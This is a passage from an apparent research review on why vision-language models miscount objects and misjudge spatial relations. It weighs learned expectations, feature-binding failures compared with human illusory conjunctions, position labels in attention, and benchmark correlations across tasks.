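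The same heads also contribute to colour errors. When a prompt gave the wrong colour for an object, such as calling a yellow banana purple, LLaVA-OneVision followed the prompt 99% of the time. Turning off the heads lowered this rate to 5%. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. A wrong count can therefore have the same cause as a wrong colour but a different cause from another wrong count.

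This copying probably originates in the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but use the same language model, and they share five of their ten most important heads for copying. Some language models also copy numbers in other tasks. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for error detection and overstated the number of errors, GPT and Claude models repeated that number in 93% to 100% of their outputs, whereas two Gemini models never did.

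### Relations inferred from what usually goes together

Expectation can also produce wrong relations. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from 2023 with yes/no questions about relations in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 said yes to 97% of the true relations, but also to about 55% of the false ones. On similar questions about objects, it said yes to about 40% of the objects that were absent.

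Wu and colleagues then counted how often relations appear together in a large set of photograph captions, the source of much of the models' training data. When a photograph showed a man swinging a bat, LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to report a false relation if that relation often appeared with bat-swinging in the captions. A general tendency to answer yes would not produce this pattern.

Their most direct example uses two questions that differ only in their subject, both about an image of a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes when asked whether a soccer player was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when asked whether a cat was. Other examples are less clear. LLaVA-1.5 had trouble telling someone walking a bicycle from someone riding one, which could be due to expectation or to the two looking alike.

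Most of these examples involve actions, and only about a fifth of the relation words in the captions are spatial, so Wu's results are only indirect evidence about spatial errors. The up/down answers that stayed the same when the position codes were mirrored are more relevant, if they did come from typical arrangements of objects.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether a one-wheeled motorcycle had two wheels. They treated the wrong "yes" as a relation error, though it is equally a wrong count. This part of their study used only about 20 images, including optical illusions, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

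### A test based on the pattern of errors

Comparing a model's answers across several images can provide evidence of why it miscounts. If it answers from expectation, it should keep giving the usual number even when the true number changes. If it misses objects or counts some twice, its wrong answers should change with the true number and vary more as the number of objects grows.

The table shows what each cause predicts. For enumeration, it assumes that the standard deviation of the answers is 15% of the true number, as in the earlier calculation for people.

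| Image | Answer from expectation | Most answers from faulty enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with three legs | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Dog with five legs | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Dog with six legs | 4 | 5 to 7 |
| Seventeen dots | No usual number | 14 to 20 |

Errors on a five-legged dog don't by themselves show that expectation caused them. An observer with this spread would answer five about 50% of the time, and four and six about 23% each. Nearly half of the errors would then match the usual number of legs by chance, and the share would be higher if the observer tended to miss legs.

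Vo's animals all had exactly one extra leg, so a model that always missed one leg would give the usual number every time. Images with a part missing can distinguish undercounting from expectation, because a model that missed one leg of a three-legged dog would answer two, while a model that relied on expectation would answer four. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed parts, the models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of their answers, which undercounting can't explain.

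Across all the altered images in *CounterCount*, the models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. When the models had to supply a number themselves, the share was still about 74%, so the list of options was not the main reason they gave the usual number.

With seventeen dots, the observer in the table would be exactly right about 16% of the time and within two about 67% of the time, with errors in both directions. But a model may also favour certain numbers, such as round ones. A model that answers twenty for 17, 18 and 22 dots alike has a default answer, even though there is no usual number of dots.

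The same reasoning weakens another result from Vo et al. They drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell, and asked how many marks that cell had. Of the wrong answers, 56% matched the pattern. But the odd cell differed from the pattern by only one mark, so if models miscounted by one and were equally likely to go too high or too low, about half of their wrong answers would match the pattern anyway.

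Asking a model to count the same number of neutral objects provides a better comparison. Vo and colleagues tested a small version of LLaVA-OneVision on images of four- and five-legged animals, and of four and five plain rectangles. It answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. On the rectangles, it was wrong 34% of the time overall. Even if all of those mistakes were answers of "four" for five rectangles, they would cover at most 69% of the five-rectangle images. The gap of at least 30 points must come from something about the animals, most likely the expectation of four legs, though legs are also harder to see than rectangles.

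A question about left and right has only one wrong answer, so the spread of errors cannot show whether expectation caused them. Testing for expectation therefore requires both the usual arrangement and its reverse, such as a cup on a table and a cup under one. Expectation should raise accuracy on the first and lower it on the second, whereas poor information about position should lower accuracy on both.

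### When weak evidence lets expectation win

Expectation and poor visual information may also combine to cause an error. A model might answer "four" for a five-legged dog because its visual evidence for a fifth leg is too weak to override what it has learned about dogs.

Bayes' rule shows how little weakness this requires. Suppose that the visual evidence amounts to an estimate x of the number of legs, which varies around the true number with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose also that, before seeing the legs, the model treats four legs as R times as likely as five. It should then prefer four to five whenever

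x < 4.5 + σ² ln R

If R is 1,000 and σ is 0.35, the boundary is about 5.35. The estimate for a five-legged dog falls below this 84% of the time, so the model usually answers "four". With the same σ but no expectation about the number, it would count five pencils correctly 85% of the time. A model can therefore count fairly well and still give the usual number of legs for most altered dogs.

In this example, either clearer evidence or a weaker expectation would prevent most of the errors. Reducing σ to 0.2 cuts the share of "four" answers to 13%, and reducing R to 10 cuts it to 27%. The error pattern shows that expectation determined which wrong number the model gave, but it doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly with a clearer view of the legs.

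Some of Alzahrani's results fit this account. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more, with no such decline on the usual images. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, its attention to the relevant parts was 35% higher than when it was wrong. However, increasing attention to those parts in 14 open models raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model.

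The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of answers when parts were missing and 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. If evidence is more precise for smaller numbers, they should have made this error less often when parts were missing. The difference may partly reflect which parts the researchers removed or added, since a dog's four legs probably create a stronger expectation than a cottage's one chimney. A missing leg also leaves nothing in the image for the model to attend to.

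Vo and colleagues argue that the vision encoder provides strong evidence of the count. They trained a probe on the encoder's output in the small LLaVA-OneVision. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (50%). But the image generator added the fifth leg in a separate edit, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the number of legs.

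They also tried to weaken the expectation directly by showing o4-mini one normal animal and one with five legs, giving the correct count for each, and telling it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. In most cases o4-mini replaced the usual number with another wrong one. This suggests that it also had trouble counting the legs, though it may have guessed after learning that the usual number was wrong.

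GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 61% with the same help. But three-quarters of the test animals were mammals with five legs, like the altered animal in the example. GPT-4.1 could have reached this score by copying "five" without counting.

Training can reduce these errors too. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two Qwen2.5-VL models that got none of Vo's altered animals right. After training on simple computer-generated drawings of birds and four-legged animals, they got 22% to 35% right. They improved less, and less consistently, on Vo's other altered subjects. If the training had mainly made the models better at counting parts, it should have helped more with those subjects. It may instead have weakened the models' expectation about how many legs an animal has.

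## Mixing up objects' features: a possible common cause

Counting and spatial errors could both come from a failure to bind each feature, such as colour or position, to the right object. A model that mixes up the features of two pencils may count them as one, and a model that swaps the positions of a lamp and a laptop will get their spatial relation backwards. Expectations about what is usual can't explain why a model miscounts plain shapes or puts a red square on the wrong side of a blue one, because no number or arrangement of such shapes is usual.

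The problem arises for any system that describes objects with reusable features. Suppose that a system represents an object by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape, and represents a scene by adding up its objects. For a red X and a green O, this gives

(red + X) + (green + O) = (red + O) + (green + X)

The right-hand side describes a red O and a green X, so the system can't tell the two scenes apart. Using a separate vector for every combination would avoid this, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 vectors instead of 20, and nothing the system learned about red triangles would carry over to red squares. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, propose that models use reusable features and therefore make errors whenever a scene contains several objects.

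In a vision-language model, each image patch has its own token, so the model doesn't have to sum features over the whole scene. But an attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens, so a head that attends to several objects at once mixes their features.

### Illusory conjunctions

The psychologist Anne Treisman found that people also mix up features when they see a display only briefly. After a glimpse of a red X and a green O, someone may report a red O. Treisman called this an illusory conjunction. To explain it, she proposed that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately across the whole scene at once, and attention then joins the features at one location at a time. In a talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, she suggested that people open a temporary "object file" for whatever appears at a particular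 place and time, and update it if the object moves or changes.

In experiments that Treisman and Schmidt published in 1982, people saw displays of blue As and red Bs. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, participants reported a blue B or a red A more often than a letter in a colour that wasn't in the display, such as a green A. They had evidently registered the features but combined them wrongly.

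They may have guessed the combination, though, without seeing a blue B. *Demystifying visual awareness* points out that the researchers adjusted the viewing time until the task was neither too easy nor impossible, and that people doing a task this hard will make the most obvious errors. *The eye that binds* provides some evidence against guessing. Most of its participants made more recombination errors than other errors, and they made more recombination errors on the left-hand letter, which they tended to report first and with more confidence.

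### Bálint's syndrome

Damage to both parietal lobes can make binding errors common even without time pressure. People with the resulting condition, Bálint's syndrome, can recognize a single object of any size but see nothing else in the scene. They also can't say whether the object is to the left or right, or reach for it accurately (Rafal, 2024, *Seeing without a Scene*). When a doctor held a comb and a spoon one behind the other, one patient saw either the comb or the spoon, never both. Another patient, shown an opaque yellow water pitcher, said that it looked like a pitcher of lemonade, so she had the shape and colour right but attached the colour to the contents.

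The best-known patient, R.M., might report a yellow triangle when shown a yellow square and a blue triangle. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* notes that he could search fairly well for an object with a single distinguishing feature but had great difficulty searching for a combination of two. *A world unglued* reports that he was also poor at saying where things were, both on the screen and relative to each other.

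R.M.'s case is the closest human parallel to a common cause of counting and spatial errors. If the brain uses location to bind features into objects, a person who loses access to location should have trouble binding features, separating objects and judging position together. *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* draws this conclusion from the case.

However, the syndrome may involve more than one deficit. In *Hierarchical processing in Balint's syndrome*, Mevorach, Shalev and colleagues (2014) tested a patient, JM. She could name 13 of 15 single objects and identify one letter shown for 200 milliseconds, but needed over two seconds to identify two. They then showed her large letters made up of small ones and asked her to name either the large or the small letter. She was right in 60 of 64 trials when the target stood out more, but in only 4 of 64 when the letter she had to ignore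 stood out more and differed from the target. She could therefore see letters of either size, but couldn't move her attention away from whichever stood out more. JM's strokes had also damaged a large area, extending into the right frontal lobe, so her difficulties may have more than one source.

Mevorach and colleagues also cite evidence that people with the syndrome can average across several items and estimate magnitudes. Some judgments about groups of objects therefore seem possible even when binding fails, which makes it less certain that such a failure would ruin every kind of counting.

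### Search, counting and description in models

If binding failures cause a model's errors, those errors should become more common when objects share features, even if the number of objects stays the same. Wrong answers should also mostly recombine features that are in the image. Naming an object shown alone should remain easy. Separating the objects, in space or in time, should reduce both counting and spatial errors.

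Campbell and colleagues tested the first prediction with three tasks on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the search task, a model had to determine whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red ones, all the models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. The same happened with computer-generated scenes in which the target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes.

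The number of objects alone can't explain this difference. But the easy task required only colour, whereas the hard one also required shape, and models may be worse at telling an L from a T than red from green. A search for an L among Ts of the same colour would have shown how much of the decline came from shape alone.

The counting task used 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worse when only colour or only shape varied, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since identical objects share the same features.

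That explanation requires a broader meaning of "binding". If every object is a red circle, swapping their colours or shapes leaves the scene unchanged, so miscounting them can't be due to an illusory conjunction. The model must instead have failed to attach the features to separate locations. The instruction to describe each object before giving the total may also have contributed, because a written list is easier to keep track of when every item has a different description.

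The scene description task is a better test of recombination. Here the models listed the colour and shape of each of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and mixing up their features can produce a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

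T = (c₁ − 1)(s₁ − 1) + (c₂ − 1)(s₂ − 1) + …

where cᵢ is the number of objects with the colour of object i, and sᵢ is the number with its shape. Nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes form 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets. Nine objects that all differ in both colour and shape form none.

The models made more errors as the number of triplets rose, which supports the first prediction. The result is weaker evidence about the second, because the error score counted every difference between the model's list and the true one, whether the model left out the green X or added a yellow X that wasn't there.

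Results from another search experiment fit the second prediction poorly. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked several models whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Illusory conjunctions should lead a model to report a red T when there isn't one, but almost all the errors were misses. With 32 letters, GPT-4o's accuracy was 50%, and since it rarely reported an absent target, it must have missed nearly every one that was there. Mixed-up features could still explain why it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of display, if a strict criterion for reporting a target turned its uncertainty into "no", but the errors themselves don't show any recombination.

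Campbell and colleagues also tested whether separating objects helps. The models saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as the same shape but different colours. The pairs appeared either in one image or in three separate images. The table shows accuracy with one image and then with three:

| Task | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini Ultra 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
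| List the features of all objects | 85% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Give one feature of a particular object | 95% → 98% | 86% → 94% | 81% → 83% |
| Identify the relations within a pair | 80% → 91% | 88% → 98% | 84% → 89% |
| Choose the matching pair | 91% → 99% | 99% → 100% | 56% → 60% |

GPT-4V improved most when the pairs were in separate images, as expected if it had a binding failure, though separate images may also have given each pair more visual tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already at or near 100% on everything. All the models listed every feature correctly when they saw one pair at a time, which roughly matches the prediction that a lone object is easy to name.

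Gemini's failure has a different cause. It listed every feature correctly even with all the pairs in one image, but chose the matching pair only slightly more often than chance (50%). Showing the pairs in separate images barely helped. Gemini had evidently bound colours to shapes but failed at the comparison.

### Tasks that take people longer

People avoid most binding errors by attending to objects one at a time, which takes longer when there are more objects. They may also judge spatial relations by shifting attention from one object to the other. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that models fail at tasks people have to do step by step. They predicted that the models would be least accurate on the tasks that took people longest.

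They tested this in three areas. In the first, people and models had to find which of six geometric figures broke a rule that the other five followed. Across 37 rules, the correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.73. The correlation was −0.97 for counting one to eight shapes and −0.88 for judging whether a rotated letter was a mirror image of another, at rotations of up to 90 degrees.

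The correlation for counting is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to rest on only eight points, one for each number of shapes. As the number of shapes increases, response time rises steadily and the models' accuracy falls steadily, so the two would correlate strongly whatever caused the models' errors. The rotation task extends the claim beyond binding, because it involves only two letters and no combination of features to confuse. A lack of step-by-step visual processing could therefore cause other errors as well as binding errors.

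The counting task's other conditions provide better evidence. The shapes were either separate or overlapped by 60% to 80%, and were either all the same colour or all different colours. Different colours made the models much more accurate on overlapping shapes, but did not reliably help people. Budny and colleagues suggest that the colours let a model refer to each shape in words ("the blue one") as it counts.

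Models trained to reason at length counted separate shapes of different colours with 99.7% accuracy, but did no better than before on overlapping ones. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate the image, counted every set of separate shapes correctly, but it also didn't improve on overlapping shapes. Listing objects one by one therefore prevents some miscounts, but it doesn't help when the model can't tell where one shape ends and the next begins, which may be a failure of the encoder.

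Wick looked for step-by-step search in the models' own behaviour, using the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning as a counterpart to response time. For a red T among black Ts, this number hardly changed with the size of the display, just as people take about the same time however many distractors there are. For a red T among red Ls and black Ts, it rose. The table compares the increase per additional letter with an earlier set of human data:

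| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9 tokens | 0.1 tokens |

People take longer to decide that a target is absent than to find one, because they have to check more of the display. The models used more tokens when the target was present, so they were probably not checking letter by letter before answering "no". They may have stopped early when nothing stood out, and used more tokens to confirm a target when something did.

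The newer models were also far more accurate. With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time, about the same as people. When searching for a black T among black Ls, Opus 4.8 was right on every display and wrote only three or four tokens, while GPT-5.5 wrote up to 422 on average. So a model can solve a search without writing out any steps even when people do that search item by item, although the model may still carry out successive steps across its layers. Asked to count one to four Ts among as many as 32 letters, the two models were right 97% and 99% of the time. The severe limits that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 are therefore not a general property of vision-language models, at least for simple letters.

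### Position as a label for each object

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for the mechanism that binds features to objects in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, then had it complete the caption. To do this, the model has to work out which shape is missing from the caption and match that shape with its colour.

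The model appears to use each object's position as a label for it. In the early layers, it matches each object in the caption to a place in the image. Attention heads in roughly layers 18 to 21 compute the position of the object still missing from the caption, and heads in layers 21 to 27 use this position to retrieve its colour and shape.

To test whether the labels determine which features the model fetches, the researchers exchanged them. They worked with the keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide which tokens to read. For two positions A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images:

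D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B. The swap was 93% to 99% effective, depending on the pair of positions, as long as they made it in the layers that fetch features. The pixels and the objects' own features were unchanged, so the position label determined which object's features the model used to answer.

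If this mechanism is general, it would be the most specific common cause yet for counting and spatial errors. A weak position label could make the model attach a colour to the wrong object, misjudge which of two objects is on the left, or lose track of which objects it has already counted. It would also explain many of the left/right errors that Cui, Yang and colleagues examined, in which the model gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about.

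Assouel and colleagues found that the labels were weaker when the shapes shared colours and forms. They then replaced the model's state at layer 18 with an average state from images of more distinctive shapes, choosing images in which the missing shape was in the same place. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Arrangement | Distinctive shapes | Shapes with shared features | Shared features, state replaced |
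|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the accuracy lost to shared features. But the researchers had to know where the missing shape was to choose the average state, so they gave the model part of the answer, much as El-Shangiti and colleagues did when they steered a model towards the true count. The result shows that a clear position label is enough to correct many of these errors, and weak labels are a plausible cause of them. Something else must also contribute, because about half of the loss remained even with the right position supplied.

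The experiment also didn't include counting or left/right questions. To establish a common cause, researchers would have to weaken the position labels and measure all three kinds of answer in the same model.

### Pointing to objects one at a time

Some models learn to point, which means writing each object's coordinates before answering. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works in Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, and whether pointing reduces binding errors in other models.

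As Molmo-7B wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19. Replacing the attention for one object with the attention for a later one made the model continue from the later object and leave out those in between. Substituting the attention for an earlier object didn't make it start again from there. The model therefore keeps some record of which objects it has already covered, and a single error in attention could make it undercount.

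The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count objects in pictures with up to ten objects. One version gave the total directly, and the other first pointed to each object and described it. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version remained accurate. In a separate search task, both versions learned to find a single target among 49 other objects, but only the pointing version still succeeded when there were many targets, even though having more targets should have made the task easier.

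The direct version never had to give a total above ten in training, which explains the counting result more simply than Haputhanthri and colleagues' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. The pointing version numbers its coordinates as it goes (x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on), so it can copy the last number as its answer. The small Go-board model could reliably distinguish the stones but failed abruptly above 49, because its training also lacked totals that high.

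Numbering can't be the whole explanation, because a control that numbered and described each object but replaced each coordinate with a dot did worse. Writing the coordinates after the description also did worse than writing them before. Looking up an object's location before naming its features seems to help, which fits the idea that position serves as a label.

The researchers also found that when Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target without pointing, it attended more to objects that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. They interpret this as interference, but it's also a sensible way to search, and people similarly restrict their attention to objects of the right colour. Attention to similar objects would be evidence of a binding failure only if it were stronger when the model answered wrongly.

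On photographs, both versions did poorly even with numbers they had trained on, though the pointing version still generalised better to larger numbers. Mixed-up features therefore seem to cause a smaller share of errors in photographs than in displays of coloured shapes.

### Drawing lines on the image

A much simpler change also improves performance on several tasks. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan them in order. Scanning by row might reduce confusion between objects because the model deals with only a few at a time.

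They scored the search task with the harmonic mean

2PA / (P + A)

where P is accuracy when the target is present and A is accuracy when it is absent. A model that always answers "no" has P = 0 and therefore scores 0, even though it is right half the time. The table shows the effect of the lines on pictures of flat coloured shapes. The last column gives the average number of errors in a description, so lower is better.

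| Model | Search score | Correct counts | Correct relations | Description errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12% → 39% | 43% → 53% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 9% → 11% | 34% → 36% | 3.0 → 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6% → 19% | 30% → 28% | 3.7 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 6% → 41% | 49% → 50% | 8.1 → 7.4 |

Adding the lines improved GPT-4o's search, counting, spatial relations and description, as expected if errors on these tasks have a common cause. The results for the other models are less consistent. Qwen2.5-VL gained 35 points in counting but almost nothing on relations, and Claude's search score nearly doubled while its counting hardly changed. If the lines worked by reducing a single fault, a large gain on one task should more often have come with a large gain on another.

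Lines could also help for reasons unrelated to binding. Splitting twenty objects across four rows leaves about five per row, roughly as many as these models can count accurately. For spatial questions, the model can compare row numbers to determine which object is higher.

Izadi and colleagues also tried other markings with GPT-4o:

| Markings | Correct counts | Search score | Description errors |
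|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Numbered rows | 32% | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Rows without numbers | 19% | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Columns | 17% | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Grid | 17% | 0.72 | 2.4 |

Columns improved search as much as numbered rows did, but did not change counting performance. Nearly all the improvement in counting depended on the row numbers, which made little difference to search. This suggests that the markings help with two different problems. They may reduce confusion among similar objects during search and help the model keep track of its progress during counting.

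The pattern isn't a double dissociation, which would require columns to be clearly better than numbered rows for search. The difference of 0.03 is too small to rely on. But a single fault doesn't easily explain why a marking that removes so many search errors would leave counting unchanged.

The gains were smaller on photographs. GPT-4o improved from 30% to 36% on counting and from 69% to 77% on relations, while Qwen2.5-VL got slightly worse on both.

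### Errors that binding does not explain

Some miscounts must arise after binding, the step in which a model attaches features to objects. Alghisi and colleagues corrected many miscounts by retraining only the output layer, which doesn't change that step. Rudman and colleagues used misleading prompts to make models miscount photographs that the models had already counted correctly. Some models also give a wrong answer when the correct count is present inside them, but this alone doesn't rule out a binding failure, because a system can contain information that it fails to use. R.M., for instance, seemed to have spatial information that he couldn't access.

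Many errors about depth don't look like binding errors either. When GPT-5.5 wrongly answers that a cube would not fit through a gap, it has usually relied on the widths in the picture, not given the cube another object's position. Mixed-up features also can't explain why left/right answers depend on the column code and up/down answers mostly don't.

Reports of absent objects are even harder to attribute to binding. A model that mixes up a red X and a green O can report a red O, but no rearrangement of a desk, a lamp and a laptop produces a computer mouse. The binding account could be extended to parts, so that a rounded grey shape near a laptop becomes a mouse. Si and colleagues propose something similar for fabrications. This extended account would also have to explain why models falsely report expected objects more often than random ones. Expected objects may share more parts with what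 is in the picture, but learned associations explain the difference more directly.

In one of Wick's experiments, Opus 4.8 saw displays of vertical bars and had to say whether any bar was tilted. It wrongly said yes in 49 of 100 displays, and it could not have taken the tilt from another bar because none was tilted. When all the bars were tilted, it wrongly reported a vertical one in 4 of 100 displays. The wording may have contributed, since one question mentioned a tilted bar and the other a vertical one. But the same model found red Ts among red Ls and black Ts with 98% accuracy, so its errors with the vertical bars came in a task that requires only a single feature, even though it did well on a search that depends on binding.

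## Several kinds of error measured in the same models

Researchers can test for a common cause by measuring several kinds of error in the same models. Most comparisons only report how well each model did on each task. A few also report how all the scores changed when researchers changed one thing, which is better evidence about causes.

### Four tasks in one benchmark

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, put together 50,012 questions about 4,678 images. They divided them into four tasks, each designed around a suspected cause of hallucination:

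- **Erased objects (19,140 questions).** An image editor removes one of two things that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard. The questions are about the missing thing.
- **Altered attributes (7,668).** The editor gives something familiar an unfamiliar property, such as quills on a squirrel in place of soft fur.
- **Changes between images (10,956).** The model sees a photograph before and after an edit that adds, removes, moves or replaces an object, and has to identify the change.
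- **Dense counting (12,248).** The model counts many objects of one kind in an unedited photograph, such as 18 cranes, or picks the range that contains the number.

Wrong answers in the first task are mostly fabrications, and wrong answers in the last task are counting errors. An altered attribute is similar to the fifth leg on a dog, because in both cases the usual answer contradicts the picture.

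Eleven open models took the whole test twice, once answering directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The table averages their accuracy, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Change in points | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects | 47.1% | 46.6% | −0.5 | 5 of 11 |
| Altered attributes | 50.8% | 55.2% | +4.3 | 9 of 11 |
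| Changes between images | 55.8% | 50.2% | −5.6 | 2 of 11 |
| Dense counting | 57.5% | 50.4% | −7.1 | 0 of 11 |

### Why the scores rise and fall together

Let x be a model's accuracy on erased objects and y its accuracy on dense counting, both for direct answers. Across the eleven models, the correlation between them is

r = Σ(x − 47.1)(y − 57.5) / √[Σ(x − 47.1)² × Σ(y − 57.5)²] = 760.8 / √(835.8 × 985.0) = 0.84

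The models' scores on every pair of tasks correlate at between 0.73 and 0.90, even though Zhou and colleagues designed the four tasks around four different causes. This may reflect a common cause, or only differences in the models' general quality. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, one of the oldest models, did worst on all four tasks, and the larger and newer models mostly did well on all of them.

The correlation also depends heavily on the weakest models. It falls from 0.84 to 0.72 without LLaVA-v1.6-7B, and to 0.48 without the three models that did worst on both tasks.

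Some pairs of models reverse the pattern. Qwen3.5-27B counted slightly better than Qwen3-VL-32B (69.3% against 66.9%) but was right about erased objects less often (48.0% against 64.5%). No single quantity that helps with both tasks could produce this reversal, by the logic of double dissociation. But the difference in counting is small, and another set of photographs might not show it.

### How visual abilities vary among people

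Basic visual abilities are less closely related in people. In *Examining the relationship between ssVEP and psychophysical measures of contrast sensitivity*, Morea, Garobbio and colleagues (2026) tested how well 35 healthy young adults could see faint stripes, see fine stripes and judge the tilt of stripes. Correlations between the three abilities ranged in strength from 0.36 to 0.45. Earlier experiments that used more visual tests also found weak correlations.

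Some of this weakness comes from noise in the tests. When the participants repeated each test, their two scores correlated at 0.63 for faint stripes, 0.95 for fine stripes and 0.74 for tilt. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities gives an estimate of what it would be without noise. For faint stripes and tilt, this is

0.45 / √(0.63 × 0.74) = 0.66

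The other two correlations become 0.47 and 0.48. With only 35 people, all three estimates are rough.

Morea and colleagues also estimated the same abilities from electrical activity in the brain while people simply watched flickering stripes. These estimates were also fairly repeatable, but the correlations between them were only 0.06 to 0.33, and none was statistically significant. One possible explanation is that attention or motivation affects a person's score on every test that requires a response, which makes the abilities look more closely related than they are. The ability to follow instructions could have the same effect in models. A model that often misreads questions will score badly on both the counting and erased-object tests, even if it processes the image correctly.

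People's scores on different tasks correlate more strongly when the tasks require the same operation. In *Match me if you can*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) had 124 people judge whether two faces, fingerprints, fired cartridge cases or stamped patterns came from the same source. Scores on all four tasks correlated, and a single component explained 42% of the variance in these scores and a measure of motivation. Motivation was unrelated to accuracy.

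Reliance on expectation doesn't seem to be a single trait in people either. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) gave 82 adults two kinds of task that psychologists often explain by expectation. In one, people watched ambiguous figures, such as a drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, and reported what they saw. In the other, they looked for faces, letters or animals in noise and in photographs of things like clouds. How readily people saw objects in the second task was unrelated to how they saw the ambiguous figures. Likewise, a model that reports absent objects because they are usually there may be no more likely than others to give the usual number of legs.

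Correlations across people and across models are hard to compare directly because healthy adults differ much less from each other than LLaVA-v1.6-7B does from Qwen3.5-27B. The correlation of 0.48 across the eight stronger models is close to what Morea and colleagues found in people.

### Opposite effects of step-by-step reasoning

Differences in general quality matter less when we compare each model with itself. Adding up the eleven models' changes after step-by-step reasoning and dividing by eleven gives

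- altered attributes: +47.5 / 11 = +4.3 points
- erased objects: −5.6 / 11 = −0.5 points
- dense counting: −78.5 / 11 = −7.1 points

Reasoning changed the scores on altered attributes and counting in opposite directions. If one fault caused both kinds of error, reasoning should have raised both scores by weakening that fault, or lowered both by strengthening it. A difference in difficulty could explain why one score changed more than the other, but not why they changed in opposite directions. The opposite effects are therefore stronger evidence for separate causes than the correlation is for a shared cause.

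The changes also cast doubt on a common cause for fabrications and counting errors. With a common cause, the models that reasoning helped most with erased objects should have lost least on counting, but the changes on the two tasks correlate at only 0.15, compared with 0.84 for the scores themselves. The 0.15 is imprecise because it comes from eleven models, several of them from the same family.

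Step-by-step reasoning is a crude intervention, however, because it lets the model examine the image before committing to an answer but also adds steps that can go wrong. If a model lists 18 cranes one by one and handles each correctly 97% of the time, it gets through the whole list without a mistake only 58% of the time (0.97¹⁸). Describing a squirrel's fur takes far fewer steps, so the same unreliable reasoning could help with the squirrel and hurt with the cranes. There would still be two causes of error, but they needn't lie in separate parts of the model.

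A model trained to reason at length loses less on counting. Qwen3-VL-32B comes in an Instruct version, which can answer directly, and a Thinking version, which always reasons first:

| Version | Erased objects | Altered attributes | Changes between images | Dense counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, direct answer | 64.5% | 55.4% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Instruct, step-by-step reasoning | 58.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.3% |
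| Thinking | 60.7% | 60.5% | 78.7% | 64.0% |

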